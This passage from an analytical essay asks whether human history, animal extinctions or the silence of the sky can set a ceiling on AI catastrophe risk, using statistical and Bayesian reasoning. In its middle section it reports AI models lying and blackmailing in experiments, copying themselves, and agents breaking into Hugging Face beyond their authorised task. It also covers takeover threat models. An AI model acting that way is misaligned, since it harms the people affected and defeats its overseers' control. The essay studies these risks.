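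Neither of Byrnes's pure types would do this. A pure searcher would have no reason to behave differently if its trainers described cheating as acceptable. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and it became more like such a person. This gives some support to people who hope to build on the human part of a model, but it means the model can pick up human vices as well as human restraint.

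### How current models behave

Language models can play the same kinds of games as the Warwick students. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University used a public-goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a common pool. The pool is doubled and divided equally among all the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, all four finish with 200.

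GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. Prompting GPT-4o to think through five or six steps first cut its contributions by about half, which suggests that the reasoning itself reduces contributions.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better reasoning will make AI kinder. But a reasoning model may have assumed that the task was to maximise its own score, in which case keeping the points was the correct answer. The points also had no value to the models or to anyone else.

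The Warwick experiment found that more intelligent people learned to cooperate when they played the same partner repeatedly, so repeated games are a fairer test. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language models played a public-goods game over many rounds and could choose between a group that could punish free-riders and one that could not. Some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level, but reasoning models such as the o1 series struggled to. The games differed from the one at Warwick, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that intelligence in a machine need not affect cooperation the way it seems to in people.

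Experiments in which models lie or blackmail are harder to interpret. Boudry attributes most such behaviour to the models' ability to continue a story. In his view, a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He may be right, but the cause matters less once a model can send messages and run programs, because a blackmail letter does the same harm whether the model meant it or was only continuing a story.

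Müller and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without being explicitly told to. They claim only that this behaviour could allow evolution to begin, not that it evolved. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing went beyond their authorised task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* calls this functional self-preservation, though an agent trying only to complete its task could do the same without any wish to survive.

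This evidence deserves more weight on the question of motives than anything we know about chimpanzees or dogs, because it comes from systems built with methods developers still use. Researchers can also change one part of the training and see what happens, but they can't rerun human evolution without the competition for mates. The experiments already count against both simple pictures, since the same model can be generous or selfish depending on how it reasons, and how its trainers describe a single act can affect its behavior in general.

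The evidence about what a superintelligence would do is much weaker. All these systems worked under people who could switch them off and retrain them, and none was far more capable than the people around it. A model's good behaviour might come from the human examples it learned from, or from training that would stop working once the model could tell a test from real use. The Swiss leaders became more selfish when they gained power, and no experiment has put an AI in the equivalent position. The results also go out of date quickly. The o1 model was less than a year old when these studies came out, and developers have since replaced it several times. Human dominance over animals is one of the few sources of evidence about very large differences in power, but AI may not share human motives.

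## Whether either case yields a ceiling on AI risk

Physicists put an upper limit on collider risk by looking for natural events that involved the same mechanism as the feared event, were at least as extreme, were numerous and independent, and would have left visible damage if they were dangerous. Supporters of the cooperative reading could try the same approach with people, since billions of general intelligences have lived and none has destroyed humanity.

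### Brains, networks and the limits of human ability

Cosmic rays and colliders smash the same kinds of particle together, so the physicists had to argue only about details such as speed. A human brain and a trained network have much less in common, even if a network can pick up some restraint from human writing. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns against assuming that future AI will share our basic instincts, and argues that current design methods, such as training systems to maximise rewards, point in a very different direction. The committee that reviewed RHIC could use iron in place of gold because it had a theory of which differences between nuclei mattered, but nobody has a comparable theory of which differences between minds matter for restraint.

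The extremity condition fails more clearly. Nature's most energetic collisions far exceed the LHC's, but no human exceeds human level, copies himself or thinks at machine speed. Bengio sees no scientific reason to think people are at the peak of possible intelligence. Evidence that humans are safe, however much there is, therefore can't show that more capable AI would be safe.

When the RHIC committee counted only collisions on the Moon that matched the collider's in both nuclei and energy, it got no limit on the risk. Likewise, if we count only minds as capable as a superintelligence, there have been no trials, and the record is consistent with any risk up to 100%.

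### One trial or 117 billion

Even if we set those problems aside, humans are one species with one evolutionary history, so the most cautious count is one trial. Let *p* be the probability that a kind of general intelligence proves dangerous. If the trial counts as harmless, the 95% confidence upper limit on *p* comes from (1 − *p*)¹ = 0.05, which gives 95%. If it counts as harmful, the lower limit is 5%, because any smaller *p* would have made that outcome less than 5% likely.

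Laplace's rule estimates *p*, the probability of disaster in each trial, rather than setting a limit on it. The rule assumes that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any trials. After *n* trials with *s* disasters, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

| How we count humanity | 95% limit on the risk | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless trial | At most 95% | 1/3 |
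| One harmful trial | At least 5% | 2/3 |
| Not a relevant trial | No limit | 1/2 |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule puts the risk at a half before any cases are considered, and one case moves it by only a sixth. Someone who initially thought high risks less plausible than low ones would get a lower figure from the same evidence.

Counting individuals gives a much lower limit. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. If each of them was an independent trial and none ended humanity, the limit is 3 / (1.17 × 10¹¹), or about one in 39 billion. If the same limit applied to superintelligences, we could build a million of them and the chance that any would end humanity would be below one in 39,000.

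This is wrong, as PRB's figures help to show. Life expectancy at birth was probably only about ten years for most of human history, so a large share of the 117 billion died as children. About 108 billion were born before 1950, and nearly all of them died before anyone had a weapon that might threaten the whole species. A Bronze Age farmer could not have killed everyone on Earth even if he had wanted to, so we can't infer anything about his character from the fact that he didn't.

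Far fewer people have had access to such weapons. Suppose 50 leaders have controlled large nuclear arsenals and none has ended humanity. The limit then rises from one in 39 billion to about 5.8% per leader. Even these leaders needed officers to carry out their orders and expected other countries to retaliate, while a superintelligence might face neither restraint.

The trials are not independent either. A sample of 117 billion people can give a precise estimate of how humans behave, but it is little evidence about a different kind of mind. People share inherited drives, and each grew up among others who could punish them. If shared biology or mutual restraint keeps people from destroying one another, it does so for all of them at once, and it may be absent in an AI.

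It is also hard to tell who would seize power if he could, because such a person may behave just like his neighbours until he gets the chance. And no one would be here to do the counting if one of the 117 billion people had killed everyone.

To establish a 1% ceiling on the risk per system by running the missing trials themselves, developers would need about 300 independently designed superintelligences, each free to do harm and none doing it. If the true risk were 1%, building 300 of them would carry a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The physicists avoided this problem because equivalents of their experiments had already occurred in nature.

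### Whether human dominance sets a floor

Supporters of the dominance reading would want a floor, a level below which the risk can't lie. The known cases provide one only if they are no more dangerous than the feared case. Human dominance partly meets this condition, because a superintelligence could have a larger advantage over people than people have over chimpanzees. But humans had drives to eat, compete and survive when they gained power, and an AI might lack those drives. The 5% lower limit therefore applies to AI only if its aims are at least as dangerous as ours, which is the point in dispute.

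The number of mammal species doesn't help set a ceiling, because the species aren't independent trials. One species, humans, was responsible for most of the recent losses. Treating all 6,065 species as independent would put the probability of extinction under human domination between about 5.2% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence, which is misleadingly narrow. Treating the 117 billion people who have ever lived as independent trials is the same mistake, except that the mammal species all share an aggressor.

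Conquests such as the invasion of the Chatham Islands, or the European invasions of the Americas that Bengio cites, don't establish a ceiling on AI risk either. The conquerors were all human, so we can't infer from their conduct how a different kind of mind would behave.

The choice of example is also biased, because people cite humans for having come to dominate and leave out chimpanzees, which are smarter than mice but never dominated them. Suppose we listed 20 clever species, including humans, other apes, elephants and crows, and counted only humans as dominant. Laplace's rule would put the chance that a clever species becomes dominant at (1 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 9%, instead of the 67% we get from humans alone. Neither figure is reliable, because both depend on which species we list.

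One real case is still enough to show that such dominance is possible, so anyone who thought it impossible or very unlikely should raise their estimate of the risk from AI. But they can't work out how much to raise it from the history of one species.

### What humanity's survival can limit

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to limit the risk of natural extinction. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. It would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long if the annual risk were one in 14,000, and about a one in ten chance if it were one in 87,000. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Using the two million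 years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a selection effect could have misled them. Extinction might be common, but if a species needs a long time to develop science, only lucky species survive to study their past. In their main model, science has a fixed chance of appearing each year. Even if science normally takes billions of years to appear, the limits change by less than a factor of two. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science in time would have done so quickly and would have a short history, so a long history is still evidence of a low risk.

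The argument fails if a species always takes about 200,000 years to develop science, because then every species that can ask the question has survived at least that long. The researchers find this implausible. Some people in Africa had artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed. Other evidence fits their limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred less than once every 30 million years.

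This ceiling is empirical and well supported, but it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it is no guarantee against new technology, and they name artificial general intelligence as one possible danger. They use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how easily a new risk could exceed the old ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the lower of his odds would make the risk that year about one in 3,000, more than four times their upper limit on the natural extinction rate.

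The record for AI is far too short to set a useful ceiling on risk. If we counted the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release as four harmless trials, the 95% upper limit on the annual risk would be about 53%. The systems in use during those years also were not superintelligences.

### Whether intelligence endangers its owner

David Klotz (2026) takes a much less favourable view of humanity's record in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as humans, without endangering themselves.

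Klotz thinks the danger comes from the ability itself. Knowledge that lets people cure diseases also lets them design worse ones, and they can change the world faster than they can predict the results. Even a well-aligned AI would therefore have the same problem. Unlike Russell's worry, this one doesn't require anyone's goals to be wrong.

Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans because it sets a whole group of species, most of them now extinct, against a single species. He admits that survivorship bias is also a problem, because we notice the simple organisms that lasted and forget the many that didn't. Humans may not be the only organisms to have endangered themselves, either. Some geologists think that oxygen released by cyanobacteria helped freeze almost the whole planet more than two billion years ago, which would have threatened the cyanobacteria themselves.

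Klotz's evidence from mass extinctions is also weak. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, small animals that could burrow or eat many kinds of food did best, and he finds no sign that intelligence helped. But none of the animals had general intelligence, so their fates can't show whether it would have helped. He also cites a study in which large-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young, but the study of prehistoric mammals found the opposite, linking small brains to extinction.

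The objection Klotz takes most seriously is that intelligence can prevent extinction. For example, people might deflect an asteroid, which horseshoe crabs will never do. He replies that no species has yet saved itself this way, and that humans have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to control them. Another objection is that engineers could design an AI without this flaw. Klotz answers that nobody knows how to separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, and that an AI acting in an open-ended world would face the same problem as people.

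He is right that a powerful ability can do harm without bad intentions, and that alignment alone may not be enough. But his case rests on one species that has not gone extinct, and about 80 years with nuclear weapons is too short a time to show whether general intelligence destroys itself.

### The empty sky

The closest analogue to the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety is that superintelligences may exist on other planets. If so, the trials that Earth lacks may already have happened elsewhere. An AI that destroyed its makers and spread between the stars might be visible from a great distance, and astronomers have seen nothing of the kind.

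Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, calculate the expected number of visible civilisations as *N* × *p* × *q*. *N* is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps 10²², *p* is now the probability that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and *q* is the probability that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. Since astronomers have found none, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper limit on *p* × *q* of about 3 × 10⁻²².

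The figure is as small as the collider limits, but it applies to a product. What it implies about *q* depends entirely on *p*:

| *p* | Expected civilisations like ours | Limit on *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | 3% |
| 10⁻²² | 1 | No limit |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Our own existence may not help, because every civilisation finds that its own planet produced one, however rarely this happens. Verendel and Häggström accept that argument, though they note that the question is unsettled. The 2018 paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* takes the uncertainty about life's origins into account and concludes that being alone in the observable universe would not be at all surprising. For example, if there is a 50% chance of 1,000 other civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is 500, even though we are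 as likely as not to be alone.

This makes it risky to infer anything about AI from our not having seen alien civilizations. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) suggests that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But if nobody else has ever built a machine, we would see no such colonisation whether or not machines can become conscious.

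The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a visible civilisation. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that hostile AI would poorly explain why we see no other civilisations, because an AI that killed its makers and expanded would be at least as noticeable as they were. So if civilisations like ours are common, the fact that we see none is evidence against hostile AIs that expand, and also against peaceful expansion. But the 2015 essay allows that AI could still be very dangerous. Suppose a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty, and the risk from AI would be 90%.

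The economist James Miller draws a more hopeful conclusion in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018). He argues that the Great Filter and a hostile AI are anti-correlated dangers, so evidence for one can be evidence against the other. If something ahead of us stops every civilisation from spreading, our future does not include an AI that takes over and spreads. This is limited comfort, since whatever stops civilisations from spreading might also kill them.

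An AI could also destroy its makers without producing anything we could see, in which case the observability condition fails. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) proposes that AI may end civilisations before they settle a second planet. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that many hostile AIs might break down before they spread, for example because of contradictory goals. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), an AI could have good reasons to spread discreetly, sending out small probes and archives without building anything conspicuous.

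Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, consider civilisations that try to protect themselves by building a friendly AI. In a passage quoted by *On Controllability of AI* (2020), they take the lack of traces as evidence that civilisations have not repeatedly tried this and failed. They add that earlier civilisations may instead have found the project too difficult or dangerous and never tried.

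Even conspicuous civilisations might escape our notice because of a selection effect. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others like us from arising there. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light would be visible here for a billion years before it arrived. If it spread at 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. At speeds like that, most places would either have received no light from it yet or already belong to it, and in the second case we would not exist to look.

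On this model, grabby civilisations may already control 40–50% of the universe even though our sky looks empty. They would still be rare, since each would eventually hold at least 100,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a civilisation becoming grabby is below about one in 10,000. That figure could serve as a ceiling only if our galaxy has had other civilisations, and it counts friendly and hostile expansion together.

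Further discoveries might not settle the matter. If astronomers found microbes on another planet, this would suggest that life starts more easily than we thought, and that the obstacle to visible civilisations is more likely to come later, perhaps in our future. Verendel and Häggström found that this reasoning works if the chances of passing each stage are unrelated. If a universe that easily produces microbes also easily produces advanced civilisations, the same discovery would be good news.

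### What evidence can do without a ceiling

Evidence that sets no limit on AI risk can still change what a reasonable person believes about it. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds on a claim are their earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the claim is that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and the evidence is that humans came to control other species. You might think this history had a 60% chance of happening if large gaps in intelligence are dangerous enough to make the claim true, and a 30% chance otherwise. The evidence then doubles the odds. Starting points vary widely. Leading researchers put the risk at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while LeCun has no concerns about extinction at all. Here is the same update for three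 readers:

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

All three have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree almost as much as before. If they also decided that human cooperation was half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, each would return to their original probability. The 60% and 30% are invented, and readers could reasonably dispute them. Someone who already considered the gorillas when choosing 20% should not update, because that would count the same evidence twice.

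Many relevant trials would bring the readers' estimates close together, even if they started far apart. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a machine has a 1% chance of disaster each time it runs, and assigns the remaining 1% to the machine being perfectly safe. After 1,000 runs without a disaster, their confidence that the machine is dangerous should fall to about 0.4%. The collider physicists could hope to persuade sceptics this way. Nobody can do the same with only one human species, so people's starting beliefs still matter a great deal.

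Like Price, Bengio thinks people who dismiss the risk have to supply the missing evidence, and human peacefulness is far from enough. In May 2025, Max Tegmark, who had estimated collider risk with Bostrom, called for companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they release one. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he put the probability of an existential threat at 90%. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it". Any such figure would have to come from a model of how control might fail, because there are no outcomes to count.
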